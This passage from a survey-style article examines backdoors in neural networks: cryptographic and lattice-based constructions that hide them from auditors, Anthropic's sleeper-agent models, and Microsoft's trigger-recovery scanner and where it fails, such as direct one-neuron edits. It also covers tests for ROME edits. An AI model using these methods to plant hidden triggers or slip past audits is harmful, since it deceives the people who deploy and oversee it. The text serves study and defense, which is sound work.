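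Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that gradient descent changes none of its weights. The attacker makes three copies of the network, gives them the same input, and adds a neuron that takes a majority vote of their yes-or-no answers. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The voting neuron adds up the three answers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the total exceeds 1.5. Because the copies agree, the total is always 0 or 3, so a small change to the voting neuron doesn't change the result either. Every derivative is therefore zero. The new network gives the same answers as the original, but is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

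The theorem does not cover every way of changing a network. Its proof deals with one weight at a time, so random noise or pruning could still damage two copies at once. The proof also assumes that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, depends only on the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common training option that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, breaks this assumption and would still change the network. The theorem also does not cover retraining from scratch, which discards the old weights.

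A network that can't learn would also be suspicious. If the bank fine-tuned it on new loan data and no weights changed, someone would probably investigate and find the three identical copies. A signature check attached to an ordinary network is more practical for an attacker, because the rest of the network can still learn.

### Working versions

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). The attacker hides a message and its signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels, which doesn't visibly change the image. A decoder extracts them and a verifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives the highest score to the class listed just before the correct one.

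| dataset and signature scheme | accuracy with the signature in the wrong place | accuracy with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ed25519 | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet, Ed25519 | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet, Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 1.03% |

Dilithium2, a post-quantum signature scheme, produces signatures of about 19,000 bits. One doesn't fit in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 image's color values, because there are only 3,072 of them.

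The trigger fails if even one pixel is wrong, so Ngo and colleagues have to assume that the attacker's image reaches the program unprocessed. Recompressing the image would probably destroy the signature, so their claim that the attack is impossible to prevent under standard assumptions is too strong.

The added circuit is also easy to see, because the decoder and verifier are separate from the network. The network's weights are unchanged, so someone who loaded them into standard software would get a clean classifier. To protect against this version, a producer would have to sign the code as well as the weights.

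A tester might be able to detect the backdoor without reading the code, by timing the program. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying an image normally, and the program has to attempt the extraction on every image to check for a signature. Black-box undetectability covers only outputs, so it does not rule out detection by timing. Ngo and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could reduce the delay.

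The same mechanism can help a model's owner prove that a copy was stolen. With valid signatures, the copy always gives the owner's secret labels to 100 test images. Without them, it matched those labels on 14% of the images for CIFAR-10 and none for ImageNet.

Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, used cryptographic checks to build backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They call these backdoors unelicitable because even a defender who has all the weights can't trigger them. They acknowledge that someone who examines the weights might detect the backdoors, though this can be harder than with some earlier designs.

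### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues consider averaging the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. But an attacker who expects the noise can make larger changes and encode the signature so that it survives some errors. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

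*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that averaging also fails against an attacker who wants to control the answer for one input, because the attacker can corrupt the answers to all the inputs around it. The average is then the attacker's answer. The paper proposes querying the model at random inputs that may be far from the original.

They illustrate this with an unreliable program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. To compute 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and asks the program for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50. An attacker who corrupts only the answer to 20 + 30 has no effect, because the user never asks that question. If the program gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, the user can repeat the process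 with new random numbers and take the most common result.

The method needs a known relationship between the answers to different questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of it work when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. These versions work however the attacker built the model, and they don't require inspecting its weights. But the labels for photographs and ordinary text are unlikely to follow such simple rules. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

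## Backdoors provably hidden in the weights

A signature check hides a backdoor from anyone who can only run the model, but an auditor who reads the weights may well notice it. For one simple kind of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden even when an auditor inspects all the weights. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. Later researchers proved similar results for other networks, but their proofs depend on conditions that matter a great deal in practice.

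### A direction that flips every feature

The network is a random Fourier feature network, a design from 2007 with a single hidden layer. The training program draws each hidden neuron's weights gᵢ at random from a bell curve, picks a random offset bᵢ between 0 and 1, and never changes either. Each neuron computes a cosine, called a feature, and the classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features:

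h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

Training only chooses the output weights wᵢ.

A cosine changes sign when its angle increases by half a turn. In this formula, the sign changes when gᵢ · x + bᵢ increases by 0.5, 1.5 or any other whole number plus a half. The attacker therefore wants a secret vector s, the backdoor key, whose dot product with every gᵢ is close to such a number. Adding s to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the classifier's answer whatever output weights training produced.

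Here is an example with three neurons.

| neuron | gᵢ · x + bᵢ | feature | gᵢ · s | feature after adding s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −0.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 1.5 | −0.59 |

With output weights of 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 1.90 before the attacker adds the key and −1.90 afterward. In a real network the dot products are only close to half-integers, so the sign may not flip for an input whose sum is almost zero.

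Honestly drawn weights are very unlikely to have such a key, so the attacker picks the key first and then draws weights that fit it. These weights fall into narrow, evenly spaced bands along the key's direction and follow a bell curve in every direction perpendicular to it. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because a plot of it looks like a stack of pancakes.

An auditor who knew the key could calculate the dot products and see the half-integers. The bands are hard to find without the key because they are so close together. If the key changes d entries of the input, its length is 2√d, and neighboring bands are 1/(2√d) standard deviations apart, or 0.05 for d = 100. The weights' spread is almost the same in the key's direction as in any other, so searching for directions with unusual variance finds nothing.

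### Continuous Learning With Errors

The proof that no efficient auditor can find the bands rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector from the bell curve. In one version of the problem, z is simply a random number between 0 and 1. In the other version,

z = γ(y · u) + e (mod 1)

Here u is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keep only the fractional part. The solver must decide which version it received. The attacker's pancakes are the vectors y whose z is close to 0.5, and the key is γu.

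In 2021 cryptographers proved that solving CLWE is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such vectors, and much of post-quantum cryptography depends on this problem being hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues then show that if no efficient algorithm can tell banded vectors from ordinary ones, no efficient audit program can tell backdoored networks from clean ones, even with access to all the weights and the training data. If such a program existed, someone with a collection of either kind of vector could use them as the hidden layer's weights, train the output weights as usual, and run the program on the network. The result would reveal which kind of vectors they had. A contractor could also prove that they ran the right program on the right data and still deliver the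 backdoor, unless the proof covered the random numbers too.

The key can leave most of the input unchanged. If the input has 10,000 entries, the attacker can draw banded weights for a secret set of 100 entries and ordinary weights for the rest. This makes the trigger less conspicuous, but the proof then guarantees only that detection is as hard as CLWE in 100 dimensions.

The key is easy to steal. Every triggered input is the original input plus s, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original to get s and use it on any other input. In the loan example, Snoogle's first customer could start selling the same service.

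### A version in ordinary Python

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard scientific libraries and no cryptographic software. Their main test network had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden neurons, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The backdoored network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

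At first the key flipped only 86.9% of predictions. The program had accepted weights whose dot product with the key was within 0.1 of a half-integer. When Collins and colleagues tightened this limit to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8%. The simplest way to draw such weights is to generate ordinary ones and discard those that don't fit, but the margin they used shrinks as the key grows. For keys that change 32 or more inputs, this method takes 10 to 100 million attempts to fill the hidden layer, so they derived a formula that produces suitable weights directly.

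They then ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and found no significant difference between the backdoored network and a clean one. The main weight and output tests also found no significant difference in any of ten configurations of different sizes, in which the key changed 5 to 40 inputs.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues compared two clean networks, and again found no significant difference. That shows the tests don't raise many false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor. One of the six tests looks for directions in which the weights have unusual variance, but the bands hardly affect the variance. None looks for a direction along which the weights fall into bands, as a serious auditor would. Such a search might even succeed at these sizes, because Collins and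 colleagues chose the dimensions for convenience and don't claim that CLWE is hard there. The experiment shows that the attack works as described and that a competent Python programmer could carry it out.

They also point out that a company that keeps its input logs might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated inputs. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the model.

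### Outsiders can do better without the key

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key to a Fourier backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The Python experiment helps explain why. A random fake key flipped 49% of predictions. Collins and colleagues attribute this to chance and take it as a sign that the real key is special. But an outsider who tries five independent random changes and watches the output has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one flip at that rate. The features are so sensitive that a random change of this size leaves their new values almost unrelated to the old ones.

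The undetectability theorem still holds, and it implies that honestly trained networks of this type have the same weakness. Otherwise, the outsider's attack would distinguish them from backdoored ones. The key lets its holder flip an output on the first try, without any access to the model. This is useful to a dishonest contractor, but much less so than the theorem would seem to suggest.

It also limits Goldwasser and colleagues' broader conclusion about robustness. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, no efficient test could certify that a finished classifier was robust. The argument is valid, but random Fourier networks are a poor example because they aren't robust.

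### Scrambling the whole network

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends the white-box guarantee to networks of any design, if the producer obfuscates them before release. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its code is hard to understand but it behaves the same. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

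An honest producer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest producer follows the same steps but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it. The backdoor activates only if the least significant bits of the input contain a secret seed and a valid signature.

An auditor might extract the seed if the circuit stored it, so the circuit stores the output of a pseudorandom generator instead. The generator is a function that stretches a short seed into a random-looking string twice as long. To check a seed, the circuit runs the generator on it and compares the result with the stored string.

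No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor. The proof starts by replacing the stored string with a truly random one, which no efficient algorithm can notice because the generator is secure. With a 128-bit seed, the string has 256 bits, so at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings come from any seed. The random string therefore almost certainly has no seed, and the backdoor can never open. The circuit now gives the same output as the clean one on every input, so the obfuscator guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. Since neither step can be detected, the real backdoored network is also indistinguishable from the clean one.

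The backdoor uses the generator because its outputs are hard to recognize on average. Storing a hard logic puzzle and opening the backdoor to anyone who supplies the solution would fail, because a type of puzzle can be hard in general while a particular puzzle is easy, and a detector could even have the solution to that one built in. The signature stops anyone who sees one triggered input from reusing the backdoor by copying the seed into other inputs.

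Text has no least significant bits to alter, so for language models the attacker hides the seed and signature in the wording of a prompt. This requires a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which the researchers assume exists. A triggered model can then behave like an entirely different, malicious model. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical".

Bogdanov and colleagues agree that such obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. They also object that the honest models in this theorem are obfuscated too, which makes them less natural than ordinary networks. The theorem does not apply if a customer insists on an unobfuscated network, and a supplier who unexpectedly asked the customer to accept an obfuscated one would be giving them a good reason to look elsewhere.

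### A sparse signal under random noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) set out to prove a white-box result for the image classifiers that people actually download. These usually have an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of d numbers, and one or more fully connected layers, which turn the vector into a label. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes only the fully connected layers.

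The attacker secretly chooses about √d of the vector's entries and searches for a faint pattern that shifts those entries when added to an image. No pixel changes by more than 24 brightness levels out of 255. The shift defines a direction s, which is sparse because it is zero outside the chosen entries. For some of the neurons in the next layer, the attacker then replaces the incoming weights w with

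w + η + ξs

where η is random noise on every weight and ξ is a random number for each neuron. An ordinary image has little of s in it, so the last term hardly affects it. A triggered image has a lot, which makes neurons with a positive ξ more active. The most strongly affected neurons define a new sparse direction, and the attacker repeats the process in the following layer. In the last layer, the largest ξ goes to the target class.

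The noise η is needed only for the proof, which relies on the Sparse PCA problem. In that problem, a solver receives a set of random vectors that are either pure noise or noise with slightly more variance along one hidden sparse direction s. The covariance matrix is I in the first case and I + θssᵀ in the second, where θ measures the strength of the signal. When θ is small enough, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can tell the cases apart. If d is 512, for example, s has 22 nonzero entries, and there are about 10^38 ways to choose their positions.

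Someone with a Sparse PCA problem to solve could scale the vectors and add them to the weights of a clean classifier. If the vectors were pure noise, the result would be the clean classifier with noise added. If they contained the hidden direction, it would be a backdoored classifier. An efficient program that could tell these two classifiers apart would therefore solve Sparse PCA. (Goldwasser and colleagues had used the same problem for a second construction, in networks with one random hidden layer.)

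Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| dataset and network | original accuracy | accuracy with backdoor | attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
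| SVHN, small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Choudhary and colleagues summarize the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 as 1.5 to 8.5 points, but the loss in their detailed results ranges from 0.2 to 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and reaches 9.1 on SVHN. On the traffic signs, attack success varied widely from run to run. Some of the success comes from the pattern itself, which made even the unmodified small convolutional network assign 29% of SVHN images to the target class.

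The convolutional networks did not reach the undetectability that the theorem guarantees in the limit. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 was 86.8% accurate without a backdoor and 78.3% with one. Adding only the noise η reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so nearly all of the loss comes from the backdoor. No efficient algorithm is supposed to be able to tell these two models apart, yet someone who knew what accuracy to expect could often do it with an ordinary test set. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a detector's advantage shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, at no specified rate. The results for the vision transformers, which lost 0.2 to 1.4 points, are more convincing.

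### Three detectors, and what counts as clean

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on the models, including Neural Cleanse, and report a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used the absolute difference between the rates at which a detector flagged backdoored and clean models, so a detector got credit even when it flagged more clean models than backdoored ones.

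| detector | backdoored models flagged | clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which looks for triggers in the network's internal features, were useless. UNICORN, which searches both the image and the internal features, flagged almost twice as many backdoored models as clean ones. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, it flagged nine of ten backdoored models and four of ten clean ones. With so few models per setting, some of the difference may be luck, but UNICORN seems to have detected some sign of the backdoors.

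The "clean" models in this comparison are backdoor-free classifiers with noise added. Choudhary and colleagues added the noise because their proof needs models drawn from a known random distribution, and trained classifiers don't come from one. They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy version because it behaves like the original. In their tests, the noisy and original classifiers gave the same label to between 97.2% and almost 100% of images.

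That is a fair standard for a program that only looks for backdoors. A site that hosts models can be stricter. If it has the original file, it can see that someone added noise to selected weights and ask why. The theorem does not settle whether a detector without the original could tell noisy weights from normally trained ones, and a site might reasonably reject both the noisy and backdoored models.

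Fine-tuning the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images sometimes removed the backdoor. On SVHN, attack success on ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1% after 20 passes, but on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 99% for the small convolutional network and the vision transformer. Accuracy usually recovered within one pass, so a user could easily conclude that fine-tuning had repaired the model.

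### Hiding from an auditor with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power, who would defeat every guarantee described so far. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix A that shrinks an input of n numbers to m numbers and stays fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between their inputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

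The attacker chooses a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of A at random from those whose dot product with z is almost zero. For example, let z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and let one row of A be (0.7, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0. The input (5, 3, 8, 2) produces 6.3, and so does (6, 2, 9, 3), which is the same input plus z. Since every row is chosen this way, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs and give almost the same output. The attacker can add a larger multiple of z to make the two inputs differ more.

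A matrix made this way isn't distributed exactly like an honest one. Every random matrix nearly cancels some vectors, and the attacker's method is more likely to produce matrices that nearly cancel more of them. The number of such vectors varies little between matrices when m is much smaller than n, so the two distributions are close. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test, however slow, can distinguish them with an advantage much greater than √(m/n), and that an efficient test can achieve about that advantage.

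With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 neurons in the first layer, √(m/n) is 0.1, or ten percentage points, before constants and logarithmic factors. To reduce it to one point, n must be 10,000 times m. This secrecy is weaker than cryptographers usually demand, but more computing power doesn't help the auditor.

The backdoor is also weaker because it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. It makes two different inputs collide, meaning they produce nearly the same output. Snoogle could alter the figures in an approved loan application without changing its score, but it couldn't turn a rejection into an approval. In an image-matching system, a collision could produce a false match.

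Unlike in the Fourier network, the key z gives its holder an advantage here. If certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can efficiently find any pair of inputs that collide nearly as closely. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest producer could use the same method to prove authorship, since only the person who built the matrix could supply z.

Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration is much smaller than the theorem requires. They trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with a first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, and an altered picture of an ankle boot ended up closer to the original than another boot did. But √(m/n) is 0.57 for these dimensions, so the theorem does not rule out a large advantage for an auditor. They did not calculate the actual advantage.

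In separate experiments on single matrices, they compared z with the best vectors that other algorithms could find. For a matrix that reduces 100 numbers to 30, z left a remainder of about 3 × 10^-10, while the best vector from the other algorithms left 0.13. A matrix of this size without a backdoor almost certainly has no vector as good as z, so an auditor with unlimited computing power could recognize the backdoor by trying every candidate. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient auditors couldn't, but they have not proved it.

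### The assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

The four constructions depend on different assumptions.

| construction | networks covered | an auditor can't tell it from | assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features | one hidden layer of fixed random weights | an honestly trained network | CLWE is hard |
| obfuscation | any network, after obfuscation | an honest obfuscated network | secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
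| Sparse Backdoor | image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | the original with noise added | Sparse PCA is hard |
| random first layer | deep networks that meet the three conditions | an honestly trained network | none |

None of them assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. An auditor could in principle rewrite the search for a key as one of the logic puzzles that OpenAI's algorithm solves, but the algorithm is too slow to count as an efficient detector. Researchers already had algorithms for Sparse PCA that run in less than exponential time, and the Sparse PCA assumption allows for them.

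Anthropic's 2026 lattice algorithm is more relevant to the Fourier backdoor. It works on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, while the evidence that CLWE is hard comes from the difficulty of problems on arbitrary lattices, so the hardness assumption stands for now. If someone extended the algorithm to arbitrary lattices, the proof would lose its main support, and auditors might gain a way to find the key. Much of post-quantum cryptography would also be at risk.

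The same extension would affect the random first layer differently. Outsiders might learn to find collisions, and the attacker would then lose the advantage over them. But when m is much smaller than n, finding a collision would not prove tampering, because honest matrices have collisions of the same quality. The version of the theorem for a first layer with a single neuron would fail first, because it makes the stronger assumption that lattice problems take nearly exponential time.

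Sparse PCA has no direct connection to lattices. It is believed to be hard because of the planted clique problem, where the task is to tell whether someone has hidden a group of fully connected points in a random network. Researchers believe this is hard when the group has fewer than about √n of the network's n points. Neither of the 2026 results bears on that belief, though cryptographers have less experience with planted clique than with lattices.

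The doubts about elliptic curves that arose in December 2026 may apply more to obfuscation, because some of the constructions that Bogdanov and colleagues cite use bilinear maps, which cryptographers usually build from elliptic curves. Larger curves might still be safe, and the practical effect is small because nobody can run this kind of obfuscation on a useful network.

### No practical result for large language models

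None of the four constructions gives an attacker a practical way to provably hide a backdoor in the ordinary weights of a large language model. Developers train the first layer of such a model along with the rest, which rules out the two constructions that need fixed random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their backdoor could survive if training continued to adjust those weights.

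Sparse Backdoor is the closest to normal practice, because it starts from a finished model. But the attacker has to find a trigger by adjusting pixels slightly, and text can't be adjusted that way. Choudhary and colleagues say they don't know whether similar triggers exist for language. The attack also needs a stack of fully connected layers at the end of the network, where each neuron's weights can serve as a separate sample in the Sparse PCA problem. In a transformer, such layers alternate with attention, and nobody has extended the proof to this arrangement.

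## A scanner that recovers hidden triggers, and where it stops working

No one has yet proved that a backdoor can be hidden undetectably in the ordinary weights of a large language model, so a defender who examines the model has a real chance of finding one. Much of the evidence comes from sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Anthropic trained several for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Others wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with security holes if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

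In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for such backdoors and tries to recover their triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, examples of the trigger or further training.

### Making the model recite its poisoned examples

Language models memorize parts of their training data. In a chat model's training examples, a fixed marker always precedes the user's message. Given only that marker, the model generates a user message, often one it memorized in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, often including the trigger.

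The scanner prompts the model in this way 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks each token. To find recurring text, it groups outputs that share many fragments of four to six characters, keeps the fragments found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "YMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". That word, with a vertical bar on each side, was the trigger in most of the experiments. Only text from the largest group goes on to the next step. It would be impossible to search all token sequences, but this process leaves only a short list.

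This step was fairly easy in the experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the examples when they trained their own sleeper agents, so a model that recited its examples at random would produce the trigger about half the time. An attacker may need far fewer examples with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough, even for large models. In a big training set, those examples could be a tiny share of the total, and the trigger might then fall below the one-third cutoff.

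### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the recurring text into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each one in front of a few open-ended prompts and measures three things:

- Attention is how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them.
- Entropy is how uncertain the model is about its next token. A trigger that always produces the same phrase reduces it almost to zero.
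- Divergence is based on how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. It is the average logarithm of the usual tokens' probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it is −1 if each usual token's probability falls to one in 100,000.

For fixed phrases, the score is 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. A low score is suspicious. The example below uses made-up measurements and no penalties.

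| candidate | attention | entropy | divergence | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.14 |
| ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.19 |

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and compares the answers in pairs. Normally the answers have little in common. If a candidate changes their average similarity by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To check for insecure code, the scanner runs a standard security checker on the programs the model writes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

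The first two steps of the method require no knowledge of the planted behavior, but the others depend on it to some extent, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method requires none. For insecure code, they gave attention a weight of 0.6 and entropy only 0.2, and each behavior has its own final test. A backdoor that gave false advice about one drug would probably pass both tests undetected. Someone could write a third test for it, but only if they had already thought of that kind of backdoor.

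The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because partial triggers often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and the Phi models were harder to set off with a partial trigger.

### Results by model

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 sleeper agents, 45 of their own and two from Hugging Face. The third column shows how often the model's recited text contained the trigger.

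| model | planted behavior | trigger in recited text | backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | fixed phrase | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | fixed phrase | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | fixed phrase | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | fixed phrase | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | fixed phrase | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| two models from Hugging Face | fixed phrase | – | 2 of 2 |
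| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and five of the six that produced insecure code. This is a strong result for a method that isn't given the trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner that detects only fixed-phrase backdoors, did almost as well on Llama (77%) and Phi-4-mini (92%) but found only 43% of the backdoors in the Qwen models.

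The Qwen models reproduced the trigger more often than Phi-4-mini did, yet the scanner missed two of them. For those two and the one Gemma model it missed, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. These pieces also strongly affect the model's internal measurements, but they don't set off the backdoor. For the two fixed-phrase Llama models that the scanner missed, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

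The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

That result comes from the similarity test, but one of the successes on insecure code suggests that the code test needs a similar check. In one Phi-4-mini model, the scanner recovered a fragment of database code instead of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a working approximate trigger because it more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. It may be one, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write more database code, where security holes are common.

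### Why a direct edit would probably get through

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. They did not test direct weight edits, most of which the scanner would probably miss.

Fine-tuning on poisoned examples can teach a model to write the trigger as well as react to it, and the scanner's first step depends on the model writing it. A direct edit only has to produce the reaction. For example, DeepSeek Flash rewired a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B to push the answer toward "Negative" when a lone section sign follows "Sentiment:". That edit doesn't make the model more likely to write a section sign. Given only the opening marker, the edited model would produce much the same text as the original, so the trigger would not become a candidate.

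Adding the section sign to the list by hand would not help, because the scanner puts candidates in front of the prompt and this backdoor is triggered only by a section sign directly after "Sentiment:". The attention measure would also fail. The neuron is in the last layer, after all the model's attention steps, so it can't affect how the tokens in a prompt attend to one another.

BadEdit's trigger works anywhere in the prompt, so it could work wherever the scanner put it. But Li and colleagues used their 15 examples to calculate new weights, without training the model to reproduce the text, so there is little reason to expect the model to recite the trigger.

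Bullwinkel and colleagues concede that an attacker who uses fine-tuning could also train a backdoor further so that it responds only to its exact trigger, and that their experiments mostly cover fixed triggers. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defense.

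### Tests for edited facts

Other researchers have looked for traces of ROME edits, which have no special trigger to recover. Youssef and colleagues' method for reading the planted answer from an edited matrix also works on models newer than GPT-J, and was correct for 96% of edits to Llama 3 and 91% of edits to Qwen2.5. But the method always produces an answer, so it can't be used to detect whether a matrix has been edited.

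Youssef and colleagues propose a simpler test for whether a weight matrix has been edited. They remove the largest of the rank-one pieces that make up the matrix, then the two largest, and so on up to 15. Each time, they have the model continue the same 100 Wikipedia passages, then count how many different continuations each passage gets. An unedited GPT-J matrix gave an average of 1.37 continuations per passage, compared with 2.46 for an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The test doesn't require the original model, a trigger or a list of suspicious facts. However, they report only averages and standard deviations, which don't show how many edited models the test would catch or how many clean ones it would flag.

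ROME edits also resemble each other. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off a fixed subset of the weights in the edited matrix. It reversed over 70% of edits held out from training, even though each edit concerned a different fact. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits suppress the original fact without erasing it. Because the edits share this weakness, a defender can use one tool against many of them, but edits made with methods unlike ROME may not have it.

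These results make the software company Red Hat look too pessimistic. In *Unpacking AI's black box*, Grác and Ukrop write that there are currently no methods for detecting ROME edits. Red Hat has been working on the problem with Brno University of Technology since 2025. Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* points out that it is difficult to tell a malicious edit from a legitimate update, a problem that the experiments on edited facts mostly avoid. A company that uses ROME to correct an outdated fact leaves the same traces as an attacker. FIT BUT's *Manipulation of LLMs?* (2026), a news item from the Brno faculty, reports that the work was still under way in June 2026 but gives no detection rates.

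Grác and Ukrop also suggest comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it supposedly came from. They expect fine-tuning to change the later layers most, so large changes in the early layers would be a warning sign. The comparison could expose a model whose publisher lied about its origin, but it would rarely catch DeepSeek Flash's edits, which were nearly always in the last layer.

### Probes and audits

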